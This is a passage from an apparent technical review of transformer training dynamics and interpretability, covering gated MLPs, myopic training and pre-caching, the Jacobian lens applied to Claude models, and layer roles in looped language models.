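Here φ and ψ are fixed nonlinear functions, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A feature that has not yet developed may have a weak signal in both branches. With GELU in both designs, a signal of 0.1 gives 0.054 in the single branch and 0.054 × 0.1 = 0.0054 in the gated one. A signal of 1 gives 0.84 in both. The gate therefore suppresses weak signals much more than strong ones, and the MLP passes on little of a feature until its signal is strong enough in both branches.

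Zhu and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured how much the slowdown still improved perplexity. SwiGLU and GEGLU are gated MLPs with different functions ψ. RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm, the normalisation used in GPT-2. The Llama-style model has RMSNorm, SwiGLU and no bias terms (constants added after each matrix multiplication).

| Model | Gain from the slowdown |
|---|---|
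| GPT-style | 0.59 |
| GPT-style with RMSNorm | 0.52 |
| GPT-style without bias terms | 0.39 |
| GPT-style with SwiGLU | 0.11 |
| GPT-style with GEGLU | 0.05 |
| Llama-style with LayerNorm | 0.23 |
| Llama-style | 0.02 |

Each gain comes from a single pair of runs. Over the three pairs of the main experiment, the gain had a standard deviation of 0.08. The drop from 0.59 to 0.11 is much larger than that, but the differences among the smallest gains could be noise. The result for the Llama-style model with LayerNorm is hard to explain. Like the GPT-style model with SwiGLU, it has a gated MLP, and its upper attention was slightly less sharp at 3%, yet it gained twice as much from the slowdown. Zhu and colleagues think the components interact, though one pair of runs isn't enough to establish this.

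With SwiGLU and no slowdown, the GPT-style model reached a perplexity of 26.21, close to the 26.15 it reached with the slowdown and no gate. SwiGLU's gate may have improved the model in other ways too, so the similar scores don't show that both changes work through the same mechanism.

To connect them, Zhu and colleagues derived an upper limit on how fast unstable features can increase the upper layers' attention scores. Let η be the learning rate of the upper queries and keys, and let R be the squared size of the unstable part of their input. If the growth comes mainly from that unstable part, then to first order, the change in one update is at most:

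C × η × R²

C depends on the current weights and gradients. Either cutting η to a quarter or halving R reduces the limit to a quarter. At 3% of training, the unstable part made up an estimated 18% of the squared size of the input, so most of the input was already stable. The formula gives only a maximum, and actual growth could be much slower.

Their measurements support part of this account. At 3% of training, the vectors that the upper MLPs added to the stream were 55% smaller with SwiGLU and 52% smaller with GEGLU than without a gate. Compared with an ungated MLP of the same width, they were still 42% and 39% smaller, respectively. But these figures cover everything the MLPs add, whether stable or not. In the calculation for untrained weights, the gate also shrinks the output equally in every direction. Its benefit could therefore come simply from making the MLPs' early contributions smaller.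 A run with a scaled-down ungated MLP could test this.

### Which parts of the model settle first

In trained models, the lowest layers usually stop changing first. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that Pythia's earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase of training, while the middle layers changed the most. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared activations at different checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The first two layers' activations became stable in the last third of training, and no other layer's did. Attention weights followed a similar order in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), where the first layer's query, key and value weights approached their final values sooner than those of later layers under both training curricula tested.

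In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and addition. Early in training, the activations collapsed into a few dimensions before expanding again. The collapse was strongest in the layers nearest the output and spread downwards, in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. This is compatible with the Pythia results because upper layers can start to reorganise first and still settle last.

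The parts of a single layer can also learn at different times. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses transformers that start with very small weights. The value and MLP weights grow first, while the query and key weights hardly change in size until later. Attention in such a model already develops somewhat late, and Zhu and colleagues' slowdown lengthens that kind of delay in the upper layers.

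He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that the unembedding in three Pythia models reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600 out of 143,000, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. By step 512, a linear probe on the last layer of Pythia 6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model was still at chance when choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

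They also applied unembeddings from later in training to activations from earlier in training. In Pythia 1B, the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the loss on activations from step 256 by 1.50. The last layer therefore held information that the unembedding at step 256 could not yet turn into good predictions, so researchers may date a layer's role too late if they rely on its effect on the output or on the logit lens.

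He, Shen and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters and changed only the unembedding's learning rate, to a quarter of normal or four times normal. A faster rate made the unembedding develop earlier. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest version's loss was 1.20 lower than the normal version's, but after 10 billion tokens all the losses were within 0.06 of each other. The researchers describe this as little effect. However, slowing upper attention lowered loss by only 0.019 in Zhu and colleagues' work. An effect of that size could easily be present here too, and the experiment can't rule it out because it had only one run per setting.

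The two kinds of timing may also interact. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while Zhu and colleagues' models use one matrix for both. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that gradients from the output end dominate such a shared matrix early in training. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the unembedding matrix of a comparable model with separate matrices, and 0.53 with its embedding matrix. With a shared matrix, learning to predict tokens therefore also changes the vectors that enter the first layer. This could make the lower layers' features less stable in Zhu and colleagues' models, so the slowdown might help less in a model with separate matrices.

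## Cutting the training signal from later tokens

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and each prediction has its own loss. The loss at a later position also trains the computation at earlier positions, because attention reads what the layers wrote there. In the text "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", an induction head copies "Dursley" after the second "Mrs" using information that a previous-token head wrote at the first "Dursley". If the copy fails, backpropagation adjusts what the previous-token head writes there, whether or not the change helps predict the word right after the first "Dursley".

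A layer can lower the loss by doing work that helps only with later tokens. Researchers have tested how much this matters by blocking the gradient from later tokens while keeping the architecture and training text the same.

### Two parts of the gradient

Let L_j be the loss of the prediction at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, but separate labels make it easier to see where each part of the gradient comes from:

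gradient = Σ_i ∂L_i/∂θ_i + Σ_(i<j) ∂L_j/∂θ_i

The sum over i alone covers how each position's computation affects its own prediction, and the sum over i<j covers how it affects later predictions. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms in the first sum and 2,016 in the second, though many in the second may be tiny.

The training signal from later tokens doesn't reach all layers equally. No attention follows the top layer, so what it adds at one position can affect only the prediction at that position. Lower layers can also affect later predictions, through the attention in any layer above them. But in trained Llama models, even the late layers below the top one have little effect on later tokens.

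*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a tension that arises because a single vector has to encode both the prediction at its own position and information for later positions. It proposes a design that sends the gradient from losses at those later positions to a separate stream.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations for why the vector at one position contains information that later positions use:

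- Pre-caching: the model computes features because they will be useful later, even if they are irrelevant to the present prediction.
- Breadcrumbs: the features that best serve the present prediction are also the ones that help later, so no separate preparation is necessary.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether a model computes features at one position specifically for use at later ones. It uses myopic training, which removes the part of the gradient that comes from later tokens. Attention can still read earlier positions, but backpropagation treats the vectors there as fixed. The matrices that turn those vectors into keys and values still learn from the later loss. A myopic model can therefore learn to use whatever earlier positions contain, but not to put anything there for later use. If it predicts almost as well as a normal model, then the features each position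 computes for its own prediction are enough for later positions too, which the paper calls the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The target is:

- if z_n = 0: x_n
- if z_n = 1: sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + ... + sin(10x_(n−10))

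An efficient two-layer solution computes sin(10x_n) in layer 1 at every position, then adds up the ten previous results in layer 2. The target at position n does not depend on the sine at position n. If layer 1 does not compute the sines in advance, layer 2 has to compute ten of them at once from the raw numbers.

| Loss after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
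| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. Linear probes on the normal models could recover sin(10x_n) after layer 1 and the sines from the ten previous positions after layer 2, as the efficient solution requires. This happened even at p = 0.01, when a given sine has a 90% chance of not being used at any of the next ten positions. The myopic models seem to have learned to compute everything crudely in layer 2. The gradient from later tokens was therefore necessary for the computation to be split usefully between the two layers.

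Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier positions from the normal model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit that the normal model got from earlier tokens. The version that read earlier positions from the normal model could use all its computation for the current token, yet it improved on the normal model by only 0.02. Preparing for later positions therefore seems to worsen the normal model's predictions at the current one only slightly. On longer texts, the fully myopic model did slightly better than the normal one at the very start, where there is little earlier information to use, and then fell behind.

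Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways. The gap in loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters up, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching. But these models started from published checkpoints that had already been trained with the full gradient, and were then trained on 10 million short sequences. The gap could partly reflect how well each model adapted to the change, so it doesn't show what a large model would learn without ever receiving the later-token signal.

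### Features that the present token does not need

Because the model uses the same weights at every position, a feature can also appear at positions where it is useless. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. For any position and layer, they split the gradient into a direct part from that position's next token, a pre-cached part from later tokens that depend on that position, and a shared part that doesn't pass through that position.

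In one task, a two-layer model read random tokens and then had to produce the tokens that had most often followed "A". As with an induction head, layer 1 has to mark the tokens that come after "A" so that layer 2 can find them. These marks don't help to predict the random tokens, and myopic models never learned the task. On real text, however, a previous-token head can form just because it helps to predict the next token, as happened in Wang and colleagues' two-layer model.

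Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Probes could read both relevant and irrelevant squares from the model's activations, but they read the relevant ones better, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The direct part of the gradient had no measurable influence on how the model represented the irrelevant squares, while the pre-cached and shared parts both helped the model represent them. Rofin and colleagues think the deepest layers are more closely tied to the next token, as the architecture would suggest.

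Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training, a gap about six times as large as the one in GPT-2, so model size can't be the only factor. The text and the method also differed. They describe blocking the gradient after the model has computed its keys and values, which also cuts off most of the training signal for the matrices that produce them. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from poorly trained attention instead of missing pre-caching.

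Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of story model, so a model doesn't seem to need the training signal from later tokens to learn simple syntax. A token's position in the original story was the exception among the features tested, and the normal model began to learn it partly through pre-caching.

For larger models, repeated training is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues examined the finished Gemma 2 2B. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and computed:

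Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

Each change was measured as a KL divergence. A feature with a high Q matters mostly for later tokens. Features related to code and other formal text had more extreme values of Q, both high and low. Strengthening the high-Q features made the model write more code and punctuation.

Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the current activation, and found that the maps relied less on features with a high Q, although such features might be expected to carry more information about upcoming text. They take this result as strong evidence that such look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs. The evidence is indirect, because Q describes a finished model and the gradients may have been different earlier in training.

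The amount of look-ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before an output mostly contained information about the next few tokens, but included more distant tokens in models trained to find paths. This is consistent with either hypothesis, because information about later tokens may also help predict the present one.

### A lens for present and later outputs

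Errors at the present and later positions reach a layer through the derivatives of the final activations with respect to that layer's activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the same kind of derivative to read what the layers of a finished model contain. For each layer l, they computed one matrix:

M_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

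Here h_l(t) is the activation at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final activation at position t′. The average covers all positions t, all t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. With W_U for the unembedding, the Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(M_l h_l))

Replacing M_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens instead estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

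Gurnee and colleagues applied the method mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readouts included "arithmetic" and "math", followed in later layers by "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the next token of the sentence. In roughly the first third of the model, readouts were mostly uninterpretable.

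To find the boundaries of these regions, they measured several properties of the lens at 25 evenly spaced layers:

| Measurement | First third | Middle band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Rising steeply |
| How sharply the scores favour a few tokens (kurtosis) | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
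| How long the top token persists across positions | Near chance | Longest | Falling towards chance |
| Share of dimensions the lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of the lens vectors, one per vocabulary token at each layer, across layers and found that these also formed three blocks. They placed the middle block between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, but describe their choice of the upper boundary as "somewhat post-hoc". The changes were more gradual in some models, and sampling only some of the layers made the boundaries look sharper than they were.

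### Changing concepts in the middle band

A concept may be readable in the activations without affecting the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the activation's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

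Swaps of the intermediate concept "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the stack than swaps of the answer "8". If the "spider" vector just contained some of the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth. In Claude Opus 4.5, the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 appeared in order. The number 21 reached the top of the readout around 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Copying activations between runs confirmed that the calculation depended on these depths. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that rearranging the middle layers does the most damage to arithmetic.

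The lens vectors describe only a small part of the activations. Within the middle band, about 25 of them were usually active at once, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance. To find out what this part contributes, Gurnee and colleagues derived vectors for the hidden concepts without using the lens. They then split each one into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder:

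| Part of the concept vector | Share of trials where swapping it changed the answer as intended |
|---|---|
| Reproducible by lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens components held fixed | 6% |

The reproducible part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance but most of the effect on the answer. Much of the model's other work didn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell close to zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed little. In another test, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which author the model named when asked for one who wrote in a passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The middle layers therefore hold intermediate concepts,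 but that is probably not most of what they do.

Some attention heads carry these concepts to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the middle band that copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, most of them in the first half of the band. When they removed these heads, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

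One example resembles pre-caching. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model wrote the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". But the planned rhyme also helped choose the word before it, so at some positions it may have helped with the present token. A test on a finished model can't show which part of the gradient produced the plan. Applying the lens to a normal and a myopic model trained on the same text would show whether the middle band depends on the signal from later tokens.

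### Does the middle band reflect the network or the lens?

The lens can miss information because it averages over contexts. Suppose a direction in the activations raises the score of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens won't show it, even though it changes the score every time. This could happen more often in early layers because more layers above them can respond differently to each context. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain no such concepts or hold them in a form the lens can't read.

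The lens also has one vector per token, so a concept such as "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second lens from the average activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It recovered hidden concepts about equally well whether their names had one token or four, so the middle band also contains concepts that the Jacobian lens can't name. However, the second lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, so it is less useful for finding where a concept first appears.

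The best evidence for a real change in the network comes from a test that doesn't use either lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two embeddings:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how far each layer's activation moved from its value for B towards its value for A. In early layers, the activation moved gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to its value for one country and then switched abruptly to its value for the other. The lower boundary of the band therefore coincides with a change in how the network handles ambiguous names. When the input was unambiguous, the lens could also identify countries somewhat before this depth, so it still works to some extent there.

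This test used only country names and provides little evidence about the upper boundary. Lad and colleagues identified their final stage without this lens, and it begins at a similar depth.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of readable concepts in a model that had only been pretrained, so next-token prediction is enough to produce them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that nobody designed this structure. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know when in pretraining it appears or how it depends on model size.

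### Checks on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's weights, so they have tried the Jacobian lens on models whose weights are public. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Both lenses worked, but the Jacobian lens worked better than the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026) describes a smaller check on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using one prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens's top readout was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

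*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite ranking, with the Jacobian lens scoring worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. A score based on predicting the next token would favour the logit lens, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same disadvantage in Claude through most of the network. They judge the Jacobian lens by whether it finds intermediate concepts. In the GPT-2 test, a bias term used by both lenses correlated with how common each token was (r = 0.66), so a frequent word near the top of a readout may not reflect what the model is computing.

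The three regions are less certain than the intermediate concepts. AXRLab's *Anthropic’s Global Workvibes Theory* cites the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's observation that open models show no clear division into three when examined with Anthropic's code. The boundaries may therefore be specific to certain models, even if many models hold intermediate concepts in their middle layers. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* now offers readouts for Qwen and ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, making it easier to compare the boundaries across designs and sizes.

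## Using the same layers repeatedly

A layer in a standard model runs once, at one depth. A looped model applies the same group of layers several times before it predicts the next token, so each of those layers runs at several depths. For example, if a model runs a group of three layers three times, the residual stream goes through nine steps, but the model stores the weights of only three layers.

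If depth alone set the roles, they would stretch across all nine steps. If they belong to one full cycle of computation, they would repeat in each pass:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Roles if total depth sets them | early, early, early | middle, middle, middle | late, late, late |
| Roles if the cycle sets them | early, middle, late | early, middle, late | early, middle, late |

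Training has to find one set of weights for A that works in all three passes, because its gradient is a sum:

gradient for A = gradient at step 1 + gradient at step 4 + gradient at step 7

Layer A can still do different things in different passes because its input changes. But shared weights make some repetition likely even before training, so similar behavior from A in each pass isn't very informative. It would be more informative if A, B and C together went through the sequence of roles that a standard model spreads over its whole depth.

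### Measuring how widely attention spreads

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compared looped language models with standard ones. Lad and colleagues had used counts of prediction and suppression neurons for their four stages, but those counts depend only on the weights, so they stay the same each time a layer is reused. The comparison needed a measurement that can change from pass to pass.

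Their main measurement is the mixing score, which shows how widely a layer's attention spreads over the text. Let a_ij be the attention that position i gives to position j. The entropy of the attention at position i is:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

For a text of T tokens, the score is:

mixing score = average of H_i / log i, for i = 2 to T

Position i can attend to i tokens, so its highest possible entropy is log i, and the score divides the entropy by that maximum. At position 4, attention split equally among all four tokens scores 1, attention split equally between two tokens scores 0.5, and attention to a single token scores 0. The score excludes the first position because it can attend only to itself. Blayney and colleagues averaged the score over all the heads in a layer and over 256 GSM8K problems with their solutions. The main patterns also held on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

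### What repeats in each pass

Some of the four main models have layers before and after the loop that run only once. Some also feed the original input back in at the start of every pass, which Blayney and colleagues call input injection.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Typical passes in training | Input injection | Correlation with a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | 0.89 |
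| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | −0.24 |

The last column gives the correlation between how the mixing score changes over one pass and how it changes over the whole depth of a standard model. A correlation of 1 means the two curves have the same shape. The standard model is Llama 3.2 1B, except for Parcae, which has its own control.

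Ouro has no layers outside its loop, and its developers trained it from scratch as a looped model. Within each pass, its attention goes through a sequence moderately similar to that of the Llama models. The correlation is 0.64 in the first pass and averages about 0.41 in the other three.

A larger version, Ouro 2.6B, provides further evidence that total depth doesn't determine the layers' roles. Its developers made it partway through training by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers, so one pass has 48. Each half of the pass follows the Llama sequence separately, rather than the sequence stretching across all 48 layers, even though the two halves have separate weights.

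Parcae has the best-matched control, a model of the same size and architecture trained with only one pass through its layers. The two models have similar mixing scores, though both differ from older models such as Llama. Blayney and colleagues attribute that difference to newer design features, including extra embeddings that feed into attention.

Researchers made Retrofitted Llama by converting the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B into a looped model with further training. It kept the original's stages, with the layers before the loop handling the first stage and the layers after it handling the last. The loop repeats only the middle layers. So its high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight of the 14 layers in the comparison run only once, as do 12 of Parcae's 18, and a match in those layers doesn't show what happens inside the loop.

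Blayney and colleagues also tested what they could read from the stream at each step. Linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice science questions generally did best in the middle of a pass, while the logit lens did better towards the end, as in standard models. But in Ouro's later passes, logit lens accuracy first fell and then recovered. The last layers of one pass leave the stream in a form suited to predicting the next token, and the first layers of the next pass seem to convert it back.

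### Could the training method have caused the repetition?

Ouro's training loss adds up the prediction losses from all its passes, so every pass has to end with a usable prediction. This is close to assigning each pass a complete cycle of roles. Parcae's training varies the number of passes at random, so Parcae sometimes trains as a standard model with one pass.

To remove both influences, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that always made four passes through a loop of 4, 8 or 12 layers, with a loss only after the last pass. Two more layers came before the loop and two after it. Each model trained on 3.7 billion tokens. The repeating stages still appeared, and their shape resembled that of the stages in a standard 12-layer model. With input injection, the last pass matched the standard model more closely, but the earlier passes matched it less closely. Although the models are small,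 they are the best evidence that the repetition doesn't depend on a loss after every pass.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found a similar cycle in larger models using a different measurement. They trained 24-step language models at a 1.7-billion-parameter scale and measured how much attention adds to the stream, relative to the stream's size. In a model that ran four layers six times, this contribution rose and fell every four steps. It did the same in a model that grew by duplicating layers during training, although all 24 of its layers ended up with separate weights. Layers that start as copies can therefore be enough to produce a cycle, which fits the result for Ouro 2.6B.

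The fully looped model was also much more sensitive than a standard model to swapping a single layer in the middle of the network. A looped model with four separate layers at each end was about as robust as a standard one. Lad and colleagues found that layer order in standard models matters most near the start and end of the stack. A fully looped model may do the work of those early and late layers in every pass, so a swap in the middle could disrupt that work too. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

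### Very large activations and attention sinks

Huginn's mixing scores don't resemble those of any standard model that Blayney and colleagues examined. Their explanation starts with the massive activations found in ordinary transformers. These are a few very large entries in the vector of one token, usually the first in the text. In the middle layers, they can make that vector thousands of times longer than the others.

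Such a token often becomes an attention sink, meaning that many heads give it most of their attention even though it has little to do with the text. A head's attention weights sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. But it can add almost nothing to the stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use these activations to divide a model's depth into three phases:

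- In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is broad and mixes information between tokens.
- From about 20% to 85%, the first token has a very long vector and attention sinks limit the mixing.
- In the remaining layers, the tokens' vectors become more similar in length, and attention often focuses on particular positions, such as the previous token.

They call the middle phase "compression" because one direction accounts for most of the total size of the activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that the strongest direction accounts for at least this share:

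M / (M + R)

If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, the share is at least 99.9%. This is true however varied the other vectors are, so the measurement alone doesn't show that ordinary tokens have lost information.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The long vector no longer formed, the share of heads with a sink on that token fell from 85–100% to zero, and the compression disappeared.

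The large activations come from very few layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Llama 2 7B to the MLP of the second layer. The MLP of the 31st layer, one before the last, cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the activations to one layer, and reports that they then keep a stable direction and constrain attention in later layers.

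Normalisation connects the large activations to the sinks. The vectors (1000, 1, −2) and (1000, −3, 1) both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0) when rescaled to length 1. Every later layer therefore receives nearly the same vector for the token, whatever the text, and a head can learn a query that reliably matches it.

### Why Huginn might be different

Huginn normalises the stream itself after every attention part and every MLP:

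h ← Norm(h + f(Norm(h)))

The first token's vector returns to a standard size each time, so it can't stay thousands of times longer than the others. Blayney and colleagues think this prevents the usual stages from forming. Their evidence is that retrofitted Llama's mixing scores stopped resembling those of the standard model when they removed the output of the MLP that creates the large activations.

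This ablation shows that retrofitted Llama depends on the large activations, but it learned its weights with them present. A model that never had them might develop similar stages in another way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing the normalisation can suppress the large activations while leaving the attention sinks in place. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at language. Huginn's lack of large activations therefore doesn't fully explain its unusual attention.

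Removing part of a finished model can give misleading results, as an experiment on Ouro shows. Ouro normalises the whole stream at the end of each pass. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed this step from every pass except the last. On logic problems with two possible answers, Ouro 2.6B had scored 64% after four passes. Without the step it scored zero, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it no longer gave either allowed answer.

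Looped models can work without the normalisation if they are trained without it. Viakhirev and colleagues also trained models with 19 million parameters from scratch, 16 with the normalisation and 16 without it on each of two tasks. The models without it did at least as well, and they did better when run for more passes than in training. Ouro failed because its later computations had adapted to the normalised stream.

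Huginn also has no matched one-pass version to compare it with. Parcae's stages differ from Llama's but match those of a one-pass Parcae. Huginn's stages might also match those of a one-pass Huginn, in which case its design would explain the unusual stages much more than looping would. Training a one-pass Huginn with and without normalisation of the stream would test the effects of both looping and normalisation.

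### When the passes settle into a cycle

A looped model can reach a point where another pass changes nothing. If S stands for one full pass, a fixed point is a stream x for which:

S(x) = x

The layers can still do different things at a fixed point. Suppose A halves its input, B adds 3 and C adds 1. Starting from 0, the values after each layer are:

| Pass | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
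| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Limit | 4 | 7 | 8 |

In the limit, every pass starts and ends at 8, but the value still moves through 4 and 7. Blayney and colleagues prove that if a whole pass reaches a fixed point, each layer has a fixed point of its own. They also prove that if a layer's input changes only a little between passes, its attention can change only a little too.

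In tests of up to 128 passes, Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's attention patterns stayed similar from pass to pass within the number of passes used in training, but drifted beyond that.

Once a model reaches a fixed point, its layers have to repeat what they did in the previous pass, so this repetition isn't separate evidence about where their roles come from. A fixed point also doesn't make the roles resemble those of a standard model, since Huginn has fixed points but no Llama-like stages. Ouro does have such stages, even though it doesn't reach fixed points.

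Blayney and colleagues then varied stability directly. In models such as Parcae, the stream at the start of each pass depends on three things:

new stream = A × old stream + B × original input + the contribution of the layers

Here A and B are matrices, not layers. The spectral radius of A is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If we ignore the layers' contribution, the effect of earlier passes fades when the radius is below 1. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix, so the radius is 1.

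One experiment replaced A with a single number in models based on Parcae 140M and tried values from 0.25 to 1.0. At 0.25, this term alone would preserve 0.4% of the original stream after four passes, and at 1.0 it would preserve all of it. The models trained with about eight passes on average and at most 16.

At 1.0, the stream kept growing when the model ran for more than 16 passes, its predictions got worse, and its mixing scores drifted away from those at pass 16. At 0.25, the scores stayed close to those at pass 16 through pass 128, and the predictions remained stable. Stability therefore helps a looped model keep its layer roles beyond the depth it trained on, though the experiment doesn't show that stability creates those roles.

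### The same weights can do different things

Even when stages repeat, a layer can do different things on different passes. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small transformers to follow arrows through a graph in which each node has one arrow leading to another node. The model has to find the node eight arrows away from a starting point, and only its final answer counts towards the loss.

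One model ran a two-layer block eight times. On some inputs it moved about one arrow per pass, and on others about two. Another model had only six passes for the eight arrows, so it had to move more than one arrow in some passes.

The researchers froze the six-pass model after training and added a linear map that changed the stream before one extra pass. One version was meant to make the block follow one more arrow, and the other was meant to make it follow two. On new graphs, the first succeeded 99.6% of the time and the second 98.2%. Without a map, the block followed one arrow in 48.2% of cases. The map changes each token's vector separately, so it can't look up where an arrow leads, and the frozen layers must do that instead.

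Much of this choice depends on attention. Wu, Hu and Zhang replaced the second layer's attention patterns in one-arrow runs with those from two-arrow runs, but kept the values that attention read the same. The share of two-arrow answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%.

What the block can be made to do also depends on its training. With suitable maps, models trained with a loss at every step moved one arrow in 100% of cases but two arrows in only 13.2%, while models trained with a loss only at the end moved one arrow in 66.5% of cases and two in 50.5%. The maps seem to select from computations that the block has already learned.

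Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, found a division of labour that developed without added maps. Their four-layer transformer updates two separate streams, L and H:

L ← f(L + H + puzzle)

H ← f(H + L)

The function f has the same weights in both lines, but only the first line takes the puzzle as input. The model updates L twice, then H once, and repeats this sequence. It was trained on difficult Sudoku puzzles and on mazes.

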